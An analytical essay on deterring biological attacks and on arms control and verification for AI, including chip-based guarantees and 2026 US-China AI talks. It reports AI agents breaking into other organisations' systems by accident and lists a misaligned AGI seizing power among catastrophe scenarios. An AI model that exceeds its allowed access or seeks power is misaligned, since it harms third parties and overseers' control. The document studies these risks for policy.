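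There is little public evidence of a weapons race. Some states may have secret programmes, but Cross and Carus find no threatened state that has started its own in response. One reason is that a state can respond to a biological threat without biological weapons. The United States, Britain and France gave theirs up and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. A state would also struggle to match a rival's programme, because countries seldom keep large stockpiles and nobody can count production capacity that would be used only in wartime.

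Open competition in biotechnology could still make a secret weapons competition more likely, because a country that says it must beat its rivals while building closed biodefence laboratories gives them some reason to suspect it. If they did start to arm, a large programme would be easier to spot than a small one, because it would probably need special munitions, trained military units and a doctrine for using the weapons. The lack of such signs is fairly good evidence against a large weapons race today, but much weaker evidence against small programmes.

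## Whether biological attack can be deterred

Even if no government is racing to build biological weapons, a state or terrorist group could decide to use one. Other governments can try to deter an attack by threatening punishment, making the attack likely to fail (denial), or limiting the harm enough that it achieves little (resilience). Nuclear deterrence relies almost entirely on punishment, because the victim of a missile attack would usually know who fired the missiles and could not stop them all. A biological attack is harder to trace and may look like a natural outbreak, but doctors can treat the victims and health authorities can slow the spread.

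### The attacker's calculation

As an illustration, suppose an attacker gains 100 if an attack succeeds, pays 10 to attempt it, and loses 200 if the victim identifies and punishes it. If *s* is the chance of success and *q* the chance of punishment, the attack is worth

100*s* − 10 − 200*q*

With an 80 per cent chance of success, the attack is worth 70 before punishment, so the attacker should hold back once punishment is at least 35 per cent likely. If better defences cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter the attacker. An attacker that doesn't fear punishment will hold back only if its chance of success falls to 10 per cent.

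These figures assume that doing nothing is worth 0. For a government that expects to lose a war, doing nothing might be worth −50, and it would take a much greater risk:

| Chance of success | Punishment needed if doing nothing is worth 0 | Punishment needed if doing nothing is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 35% | 60% |
| **50%** | 20% | 45% |
| **30%** | 10% | 35% |
| **10%** | None | 25% |

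Defence and punishment can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. If the victim has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and would then punish it 70 per cent of the time, the overall chance of punishment is 35 per cent. As with any threat, deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of that chance, so a secret ability to trace attacks does not add to deterrence.

### Working out who was responsible

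Before a government can punish a biological attack, it has to establish that one occurred. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), lists several warning signs: a new or engineered agent, unusual symptoms, an odd pattern of illness across people, animals and plants, and a credible threat. Investigators then need early samples, a clear picture of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference data to compare the samples with.

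Genetic evidence can sometimes link an engineered agent to a laboratory. Each laboratory has its own habits in choosing and joining pieces of DNA, and software can learn to recognise them. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9 per cent of a set of engineered plasmids, the small loops of DNA that biologists use as tools.

Epidemiological evidence, such as when and where people fell ill, can point to the time and place of a release. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind. Intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a defector's account, is often the only evidence of who gave the order.

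Pieces of evidence that are each weak alone may be convincing together. Suppose investigators start with a 10 per cent suspicion of a particular state, or odds of 1 to 9. They find genetic evidence that is eight times as likely if that state is guilty, which raises the odds to 8 to 9, or about 47 per cent. A pattern of cases that is three times as likely if the state is guilty raises the probability to 73 per cent, and an intercepted message that is ten times as likely raises it to 96 per cent. But multiplying the odds this way works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and they may not be if the attacker planted more than one of them to frame another country.

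The genetic methods also have serious limits. The winning system in 2020 was wrong nearly one time in five, and such systems can recognise only laboratories whose work is in their training data. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens mostly keep their sequences out of public collections, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think that covering these laboratories would take datasets ten to a hundred times larger than today's. Nobody yet knows whether AI could help an attacker hide its genetic traces.

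Tracing a pathogen to the right laboratory may not identify the attacker. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The FBI traced it to a US Army laboratory, but took until 2008 to name a suspect, Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked there. He died before he could be tried, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax had come from.

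That investigation took place in the victim's own country, with full access to the laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and outsiders needed well over a decade to show that the anthrax had come from the plant. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 after more than six years. The 2022 US biodefence strategy aimed to characterise a biological threat within a week of getting a suitable sample, but that means identifying the agent and how dangerous it is, which is much easier than finding out who released it.

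The 2022 strategy called for foreign partnerships to help attribute attacks, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, so *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) exaggerates in saying that it does not discuss attribution at all. The United States has since made attribution harder. In 2025 its health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, though a court ordered it to restore some of the money, and the country has left the World Health Organization. No single federal authority oversees the procedures for investigating a suspicious outbreak, in which police want to preserve samples as evidence and doctors want to share them quickly.

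An international finding might persuade governments that distrust American intelligence. The UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate an alleged biological attack, but has never done so. PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, considers this mechanism operational, while Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it lacks the standing technical capacity to do the job well. Both could be right, because a team ready to travel may still lack the laboratories and data to identify the attacker.

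### Whether to threaten nuclear retaliation

Until Nixon gave up American biological weapons, the United States planned to answer a biological attack with biological weapons. Mauroni (2021) writes in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* that the United States then turned to the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was its policy during the 1991 Gulf War and remained so thirty years later. Britain, France and Russia also keep this option open. Britain has promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserves the right to use them if biological or chemical threats make it necessary.

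Supporters of threatening nuclear retaliation argue that a very large biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear one, and that a state that has renounced biological weapons needs some way to respond on that scale. They can point to Iraq, which had biological weapons in 1991 and did not use them. But Iraq also faced a coalition that could have overthrown its government without nuclear weapons, so its restraint does not show which threat deterred it.

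Eva Siegmann objects to the policy in *Deterrence without destruction* (2024), a commentary for the European Leadership Network. She argues that nuclear deterrence depends on identifying the attacker quickly, which may be impossible after a biological attack. She also argues that using nuclear threats against biological weapons could weaken the taboo on nuclear use, at a time when Western governments are condemning Russia for nuclear blackmail over Ukraine. In *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, Parthemore and Weber (2021) likewise wanted the United States to drop the policy, because they thought it risky and less effective than good defences.

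Siegmann goes too far when she says that the attribution problem makes deterrence by punishment "inapplicable". In the illustration, a 35 per cent chance of punishment was enough to deter an attacker that was 80 per cent likely to succeed. Because nuclear retaliation is so severe, an even smaller chance of it might be enough. If the attacker stood to lose 2,000 from it instead of 200, the required chance would be only 3.5 per cent.

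But a government might be very reluctant to use nuclear weapons on disputed evidence. Suppose the victim has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, and the attacker thinks it would then use nuclear weapons one time in 20. The chance of nuclear retaliation is 2.5 per cent, which is too low to deter. If the victim would instead impose a lesser punishment, worth 200, in four cases out of five, the chance of punishment is 40 per cent, which is enough. If the attack killed a million people, the attacker might expect an identified culprit to face nuclear retaliation more often, perhaps one time in ten, and the nuclear threat would also deter. Nuclear threats therefore make more sense against the worst attacks than against small or ambiguous ones.

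Siegmann's objection about the taboo is harder to test, since threatening to use a weapon is different from using it. But the policy does create an opening for false accusations like those Russia has already made about laboratories in Ukraine. If governments came to accept biological attack as a reason for nuclear use, a state that wanted to use nuclear weapons for other reasons could claim that someone had attacked it with disease. Attribution is slow enough that nobody could disprove the claim in time. Even a government that wants to keep the threat therefore has a good reason to limit it to very large attacks.

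### Attackers whom punishment may not reach

An attacker that expects to stay unidentified has little to fear from even a severe threat. PRIF expects that some attackers could exploit this with small or targeted attacks. A state might also stage an attack so that the evidence pointed to another country. Nuclear powers seldom face this problem, because few states have nuclear weapons and a missile's path shows where it came from. A smuggled nuclear bomb, like a biological attack, would be harder to trace.

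Specialists disagree about whether terrorists can be deterred from biological attack. Mauroni argues that terrorist groups have leaders whom threats of retaliation can influence, while Nabi worries about groups that reject the taboo on biological weapons. Whether deterrence works depends on what a group has to lose. A group that governs territory, relies on a foreign sponsor or wants popular support has reasons for restraint, and its sponsor has even more, but a group that welcomes its own destruction has none. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make effective biological weapons, and in 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway even though the police were already investigating it.

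The risk that a contagious disease may spread back to the attacker's own country can also deter an attack. In the illustration, suppose an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of success expects to lose 60 from this blowback. The attack is then worth only 10 before accounting for punishment, and a 5 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter it. Blowback can restrain even a state that is sure nobody will identify it as the attacker. Nuclear attacks have no close equivalent, since a state that destroys a distant city has far more to fear from retaliation than from its own weapon.

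But blowback deters only attackers who care about the people it would harm. A government usually has a population, an army and an economy to protect, while a small group that wants mass death may see the spread of the disease as a success. Blowback also does not deter the use of agents such as anthrax, which do not pass from person to person. Even a state may discount the risk of blowback if its leaders believe they can protect their own people.

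Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that very few people have so far had both the ability and the desire to use biological weapons, and that those who understood the dangers best have usually been the least willing. They expect AI and cheaper biotechnology to put that ability within reach of people who don't share that restraint. If so, deterrence will depend increasingly on defences that work whoever the attacker is.

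### Making an attack fail

Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber, both former Pentagon officials, proposed denial as the basis of American strategy after COVID-19. They wanted to make biological attacks on a large scale "so ineffective as to be futile", and they thought that the pandemic had shown that the tools existed:

- Genetic sequencing, including of wastewater from cities, ships and military bases, would give early warning of a dangerous agent.
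- Fast tests would show who was infected. South Korea had developed a COVID-19 test in two weeks.
- Vaccines built on a common platform would follow quickly. One COVID-19 candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and development and approval then took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more.
- Protective equipment, along with vaccines and antibiotics distributed in advance, would protect against known agents such as anthrax.

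Parthemore and Weber also wanted the United States to display these capabilities. Between 2011 and 2015, it held the Able Response exercises with South Korea to prepare for a North Korean biological attack. Parthemore and Weber thought one aim was to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worthwhile.

Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's deterrence studies centre, replied two weeks later that denial could not work. The United States had approved vaccines for only two of the ten leading biological warfare agents. Its detectors gave warning 24 to 48 hours after a release, by which time many people would already have breathed the agent in. It also had hundreds of unprotected cities. He saw Able Response and the American vaccine programme as ways to reduce casualties, not to deter attacks, and concluded that punishment should remain the primary approach.

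His facts are a good argument against relying on denial alone, but he sets the standard too high when he says that a defender must convince an adversary that any attack would fail. In the illustration, defences that stop seven attacks in ten reduce the chance of punishment needed for deterrence from 35 per cent to 10 per cent. Partial denial is therefore most useful where attribution is poor. Only nearly complete denial can stop an attacker that does not fear punishment.

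The speed of a defence matters as well as its quality. A vaccine that arrives after 11 months could save many lives, but it would not stop an enemy that only needed to make an army ill for two weeks. Nabi adds that defences built for natural pandemics may fail against an agent designed to evade them. The 2022 US strategy aimed for tests within 30 days, repurposed treatments within 90 and vaccines within 100, and he thinks these targets all assume the disease will behave like a natural one. His criticism applies more to vaccines and drugs than to masks and other protective equipment, which do not have to be matched to a particular agent.

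Biological defences have a large advantage over missile defences because better hospitals and faster vaccines do not threaten anyone's ability to retaliate, as a missile shield might. No state openly relies on disease to deter its enemies. The main exception is defences that would also protect an attacker from its own weapon. If a government suddenly vaccinated its whole army against a rare disease, its neighbours might reasonably suspect that it was planning to spread it.

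### Acting before an attack

The US military has begun to look for a broader approach. INSS's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, a National Defense University (NDU) study that drew on interviews and two workshops in 2025, found that the United States had no overall strategy for deterring biological weapons and had not properly communicated one. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for both nuclear deterrence and biological defence, spoke at the study's launch in March 2026 (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). In *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, Mauroni and Cross (2025) similarly criticised the United States for relying on a strategy from the last century.

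Giordano (2026), in *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats*, argues that deterrence requires resilience and the ability to trace attacks, respond to them and penalize attackers. He would also extend "biodeterrence" to any attack meant to cause biological harm, including attacks with explosives and radiation. That definition would cover most of warfare and make it harder to work out what is different about attacks that use disease.

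At the end of March 2026, in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, Diane DiEuliis, one of the framework's co-authors, and James Giordano criticised the traditional reliance on denial as reactive. They argued that detectors may miss a new agent, and that an attacker could do a lot of damage while countermeasures are being developed and distributed. They want to add two approaches that begin before an attack. Disruption would target a particular weapons programme, for example by intercepting equipment, imposing sanctions or interfering with its computer networks. Diminishment would reduce a rival's capacity over a longer period by limiting its access to specialised materials, foreign investment and expertise.

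In the illustration, both approaches would raise the cost of trying. If that cost rose from 10 to 40, an attack with an 80 per cent chance of success would be worth 40 to the attacker before accounting for punishment, and a 20 per cent chance of punishment would deter it. DiEuliis and Giordano are right that much of denial takes effect only after an attack has begun. Vaccines and protective equipment that people already have are an exception, and an attacker can take them into account when planning.

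Disruption is much easier to justify against a nuclear programme than a biological one. Making enriched uranium or plutonium takes large, specialised facilities that inspectors and spies can look for, whereas a biological programme can use equipment that hospitals and drug companies buy every day. A government trying to limit a rival's biological weapons could end up restricting its medical research, and the rival would probably see this as an attempt to hold back its economy. DiEuliis and Giordano acknowledge that pressure could push programmes further into hiding and slow useful science. Their proposal therefore depends on better intelligence about biology, which they also call for.

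### Whether resilience is a different kind of deterrence

Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, and her colleagues argue that neither punishment nor denial is enough when attackers are numerous and hard to trace. They propose "deterrence by resilience", which means limiting an attack's effects and recovering so quickly that the attacker gains no strategic benefit. They think this could discourage attackers even without clear attribution or a threat to retaliate.

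The plan covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and recovery. It includes a national monitoring system, more domestic production of medicines, and a reserve of private biotechnology capacity that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on the scheme under which US airlines lend aircraft to the military. It also includes clinical trials that hospitals could start quickly, because the United States was slow to find out which treatments worked against COVID-19.

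Much of this is deterrence by denial under another name. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define denial partly as preventing an adversary from "achieving its objectives", and an attacker who wants to cause lasting damage fails if the country recovers quickly. Parthemore and Weber had already included early detection and rapid vaccines in their version of denial. Attribution, which is also part of the Belfer plan, mainly supports punishment.

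The two approaches also have the same effect on the attacker's calculation. Suppose 40 of the 100 the attacker hopes to gain comes from immediate deaths and panic, and 60 from years of economic and political damage. If resilience prevents 50 of that lasting damage, success is worth 50. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the attack is then worth 30 before punishment, and a 15 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter it. Halving the chance of success instead would have the same effect.

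Denial and resilience discourage different attackers. A country's ability to recover is most likely to discourage a state that wants to weaken it for years. It is much less likely to discourage a state that needs only a few weeks of confusion to seize territory, or a group that wants to kill people. Resilience can also help after denial has failed, for example when an agent spreads for months before anyone notices it. A nuclear war between major powers would leave far less to recover with, which is one reason nuclear strategists have paid more attention to preventing an attack than to surviving it.

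The claim that resilience could deter without a threat of punishment is the weakest part of the proposal. For an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of success and no fear of punishment, resilience would have to cut the value of success from 100 to 12.5. Few health systems could be relied on to do that. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and, by an IMF estimate, cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. Would-be attackers have therefore seen how much damage a new disease can do to rich countries, though any that are states probably suffered too.

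To be deterred, an attacker must also believe that its target is resilient. It is harder for a government to prove that its hospitals would cope with an unknown disease than to show that its nuclear submarines are at sea. Regular public exercises and a good response to the next natural outbreak would help. The cuts to American public health make the country's resilience less credible.

Spending on resilience is easier to defend than the theory behind it, because most of what would limit a deliberate epidemic would also limit a natural one. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are useful only against an enemy. Some work helps only against deliberate attacks, such as tracing who was responsible, and Nabi worries that pandemic programmes take money from it. By his figures, the United States spent about $20 billion on pandemic preparedness in the 2024 financial year, mostly on vaccines, clinical trials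 and disease monitoring.

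## Agreements and verification as a way out of a race

A government can act alone to threaten a rival or prepare for its attack, but an agreement to limit weapons requires the consent of a rival that the government distrusts and may one day fight. Enemies have signed such agreements anyway, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### Why enemies limit their arms

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three purposes: to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less expensive to prepare for. Two governments can want all three while remaining enemies. Arms control in this sense doesn't require fewer weapons. It could include a hotline or a deal to replace vulnerable missiles with better protected ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes the same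 point in terms of game theory: war is not a zero-sum game, so some outcomes are better for both sides.

Each side may still be tempted to cheat. An agreement will last only if it limits something both sides can count, cheating can be detected in time to respond, and the response leaves the cheater worse off.

The illustrative race game used earlier shows how good detection has to be. When a two-sided race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each state gets 60 if both hold back, 80 if it races alone and 20 if both race. Suppose that a state that catches its rival cheating starts racing too, early enough to bring both down to 20. If *d* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth

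80(1 − *d*) + 20*d* = 80 − 60*d*

This is less than 60 once *d* is above one third, so the agreement would hold even if inspectors missed more than half of all violations. But if neither state sees any risk of catastrophe, the required chance of detection rises to 80 per cent. Governments therefore need much better inspections when they think the race is safe than when they fear it.

Detecting a violation achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Fred Iklé, then an analyst at RAND, made this point in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* He warned that a democracy might prefer to explain away evidence of cheating, because a response would be expensive and unpopular. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. The United States left the treaty five years later, and Russia kept the missile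 at issue throughout that time.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. Under the INF Treaty, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts solved this with a detector that picked up the different patterns of neutrons from the warheads. Experts on both sides could check the readings against an objective standard.

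Chips and large data centres are fairly easy to count. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, a frontier project needs many thousands of them, and the data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity. Algorithms cannot be counted reliably, because a researcher can carry one out on a memory stick or in her head.

AI capabilities can be verified only in part. Inspectors can test a model, but its owner might show them a weaker version or train it further after they leave. Fujimoto and Benz find no AI equivalent of the neutron detector, meaning no test that reveals a harmful capability before it does harm. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

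Counting chips is an indirect way to measure AI capability, which is what governments fear, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a limit of 90,000 chips would have to fall to 10,000 within two years to keep blocking that capability. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that negotiations are slow and that AI may have changed before they finish. Kissinger and Allison also pointed out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would therefore have to bind companies that have not signed it.

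### Guarantees built into chips

Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. One proposed remedy is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. It could certify that a training run stayed within an agreed limit, or block work that broke the rules. *Part III* of a series on the idea (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival states might come to trust such a device.

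The obvious fear is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets the chip's designer control or deceive it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, but the company denied building any. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could review an existing design line by line, or develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other. If they trusted each other too little for that, each side could make its own guarantee processor. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if the results did not match. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Both sides would still need to trust the casing around the two processors, though each could build a casing around the other's.

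A secure design is no use if somebody alters the chips in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and resident inspectors from each bloc, sealed shipping, and laboratory tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* altered devices is

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

This gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, near certainty for 10,000, and a chance below 10 per cent for 100. The method is therefore strongest against a secret attempt to train a frontier model, which would take a large number of chips. It is weak against theft, because one compromised device might be enough to copy a finished model out of the system.

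The larger gap is that a state could quietly stockpile older chips that lack guarantees, or make new ones in an undeclared factory. Aarne and Petrie propose registering factories, chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing. That would be harder in China now than a few years ago, because American export controls have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

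Engineers have demonstrated parts of this system but not the whole. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can sign a report proving its identity and what software controls it, and projects such as OpenTitan publish security-chip designs that anyone can examine. But companies built these products for commercial customers, who seldom have to worry that a hostile government owns the machine. In 2025, university researchers with physical access to a server used cheap equipment to defeat comparable commercial protections. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take time.

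### How much warning there would be

A new data centre takes many months to build, so inspectors and satellites could give plenty of warning of one. They would give far less warning if a state switched an existing data centre from permitted work to forbidden research.

Suppose a forbidden project takes six months. Inspectors visit every three months and need a month to reach a conclusion, and governments take another month to respond. If the project starts the day after a visit, the response comes about five months later, a month before the project finishes. If AI has already made research ten times faster, the project takes about 18 days and, with a random start date, finishes before the next visit four times out of five. In an intelligence recursion this fast, periodic inspections would be nearly useless, and an agreement would depend on devices that report continuously or block the work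 automatically. Nobody has yet built this most automated form of verification.

This is a strong reason to negotiate before research speeds up that much. It also means that an agreement has the same problem as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), since both need a warning sign early enough to act on.

### When proof gives too much away

Evidence that a state is complying with an agreement may also help its enemies. A register of data centres could be used as a list of targets, and an inspector who checks a training run might learn how to reproduce it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argued that states sign so few arms agreements because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often makes the other less secure.

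Inspections can make a good agreement unacceptable if they leave a state more exposed to attack. Suppose an agreement is worth 40 units more to a state than an unrestricted race, and the state would lose 400 units in a crippling attack on its data centres. If inspections raised the chance of such an attack by more than 10 percentage points, the state would be better off refusing them.

Inspections can sometimes be limited to what inspectors need to know. With the neutron detector, they could identify a missile without learning the design of its warhead. A guarantee processor might similarly confirm that a model was below a threshold and disclose nothing else, which would protect trade secrets. It would do less to hide the data centre's location, so a state would need data centres that could survive an attack even if the enemy knew where they were. The dispersed and protected projects that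 Mazarr favours would therefore make inspections easier to accept, while MAIM, which needs projects to stay vulnerable to attack, would make them harder to accept.

### Racing compared with cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a state's own interest, regardless of its effects on others. They define racing as making AI policy mainly to reach AGI before others do. In their reconstruction, the case for racing requires that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a state's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or likely to.

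They also give some better arguments for racing than fear of China. If AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it would delay those benefits. Safety researchers may learn little from weak models and may need strong ones to help with the research, so slowing AI down might also slow safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is too dangerous even if the four assumptions hold. They list five ways it could end in catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AGI might seize power, or the people who control an obedient one might. A rival might start a preventive war. Rapid change might damage one institution after another until society collapsed, or people might hand so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the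 others. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

They also question whether the winner would dominate everyone else, and whether rivals are bound to race. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. But an opponent decides partly in response to what one does, and cooperation or carefully designed threats can influence that decision.

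In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the rival's choice doesn't depend on what the state does, racing is always better. But if the rival is certain to race when it sees the state racing, then racing brings 2, and holding back is better if it gives more than a two-thirds chance that the rival will hold back too. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little. The example does show that a state can escape the dilemma without any change in what either side wants, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

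That condition is the weak point in their preference for cooperation. Cooperation could bring most of the benefits of AGI at much lower risk, but a state that holds back in the hope of influencing a rival gains nothing if the rival is racing in secret. Their argument against racing is a convincing reason to seek an agreement, but whether a state should hold back before it has one depends on how well it can see its rival's work.

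### Whether an agreement needs a threat behind it

Defenders of deterrence say that a promise without a penalty will not restrain a government that expects to gain by breaking it. Their best example is the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it helped write the treaty against such weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that states will agree to AI inspections only if the alternative is sabotage.

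In the illustrative game, the only penalty for cheating was that the other state started racing too. If a state that was caught also lost 40 through sanctions or the loss of chip supplies, it would end up with −20 instead of 20. Cheating would then be worth 80 − 100*d*, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 33 to 20 per cent. Threats can therefore make up for imperfect inspections. Aarne and Petrie likewise assume that states can deter any tampering they can detect by threatening to retaliate.

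The best penalties for breaking an agreement would be ones a government would not hesitate to impose, such as restarting its own AI programme or cutting off the violator's supply of chips. They need not involve sabotage or war. Threats to bomb a nuclear power's data centres are harder to believe, and they give that power a good reason to keep inspectors out.

Deterrence and agreement support each other when both sides know the rule, can see a violation and expect a limited response. They conflict when a state threatens any large AI project, even one that breaks no rule, because its rival will then want to hide its projects. An agreement also tells a state what it must do to avoid punishment, which threats alone cannot do. Schelling thought every threat needed this promise.

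Neither works against a state that gains a decisive advantage before anyone notices, because a threat to respond later does not deter a government that expects nobody to be able to respond.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, as their officials did once before in Geneva in May 2024, but they have not agreed to any limits on it.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the May meeting, the two countries set up bodies to manage trade and introduced a framework that China calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The main steps on AI came in September. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, held in New York. Days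 later, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which describe the same agreement in different words. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use that term. The difference probably matters little for now because the texts otherwise match, but it would matter in a treaty, where a limit on superintelligence and a limit on AI could cover very different systems.

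The incident channel is, in theory, the most useful of these steps. The superpowers opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear accidents that might look like an attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems by accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not deliberate. A phone call alone would not be enough, since an attacker would also say it had been an accident. The government making the call would need to share evidence, such as the agents' logs, which it might not want to do.

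Neither government has published a definition of an incident or said who will take the other's calls. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides use the November dialogue to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one.

Bessent described a more modest agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would be on 27 November. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, still treated the round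 as upcoming. By early December there was no clear public confirmation that it had taken place.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on a Czech news site, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The understanding fails all three tests for an agreement because it has nothing to count, no way to detect a violation and no stated response to one.

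The talks that certainly took place in November were military. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month. These channels predate the AI dialogue and were not set up for AI, but officers would probably use them if an autonomous drone caused a collision.

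| | What the governments have agreed | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI dialogue** | Both announced it in writing | One round in September, a second scheduled for 27 November but not clearly confirmed |
| **Incident channel** | Both announced it in writing | No published rules or sign that it is working |
| **Sharing of testing methods** | Bessent said he expected it | No published result |
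| **Human control of military action** | Bessent described an understanding, while China's account mentions only human control of AI | No text and no way to check |
| **Military crisis communication** | Both agreed in September to strengthen it | Working group met on 2 and 3 November |

Fujimoto and Benz would call most of these steps confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without limiting what either side may build. They suggest it may be too early for AI arms control proper, because governments are still working out what they want from AI. Confidence-building measures could prepare for limits by giving officials shared definitions and some practice at exchanging sensitive information.

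Neither government has shown much interest in going further. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than the better measurements suggest. A leader who thinks he is that far ahead has little reason to accept limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that this confidence gives Trump more room to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

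The chip dispute has continued alongside the diplomacy. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that any American plan to put monitoring devices in chips would be another export control. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over chips could also delay the incident channel, which both sides need most when relations are bad.

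### Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have spent far longer trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and their experience is discouraging. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities, accept visits and allow investigations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The illustrative game supports their argument, provided that inspectors have a fair chance of detecting cheating. That is seriously in doubt for biology, because a small weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory.

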